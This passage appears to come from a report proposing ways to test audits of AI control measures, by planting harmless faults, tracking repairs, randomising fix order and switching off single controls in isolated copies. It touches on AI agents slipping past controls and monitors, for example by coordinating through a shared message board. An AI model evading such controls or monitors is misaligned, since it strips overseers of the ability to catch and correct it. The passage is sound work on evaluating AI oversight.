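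Planted faults would give results sooner. A few trusted people would introduce harmless faults, such as a missing approval or a simulated record of misbehaviour, and see whether the auditors found them. If the auditors found 40 out of 50, their estimated sensitivity to such faults would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. Including the same number of sound controls would allow specificity to be measured too. METR has done similar work, taking part in an exercise to test defences from inside Anthropic and stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring. The main weakness is that people can plant only faults they have thought of, and few would have thought of hundreds of agents sharing a message board.

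Every finding would also need a record of when the auditors made it, who was responsible, and when an outsider confirmed the repair. Otherwise, a good audit could look useless because the faults it found were repaired before they caused failures. If a developer has more low-risk findings than it can fix at once, it could choose the order by lottery, as OSHA did with its inspections. Comparing controls repaired early with those repaired late would show whether acting on the audit prevents failures.

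Researchers would have to repeat the study as models improve, because auditors who can recognise weak controls on today's agents may not recognise them on more capable ones. They would also need evidence on how control failures could lead to a catastrophe. Developers could provide some of this evidence by switching off one control in an isolated copy of their systems and recording how often the remaining controls stop the agents.
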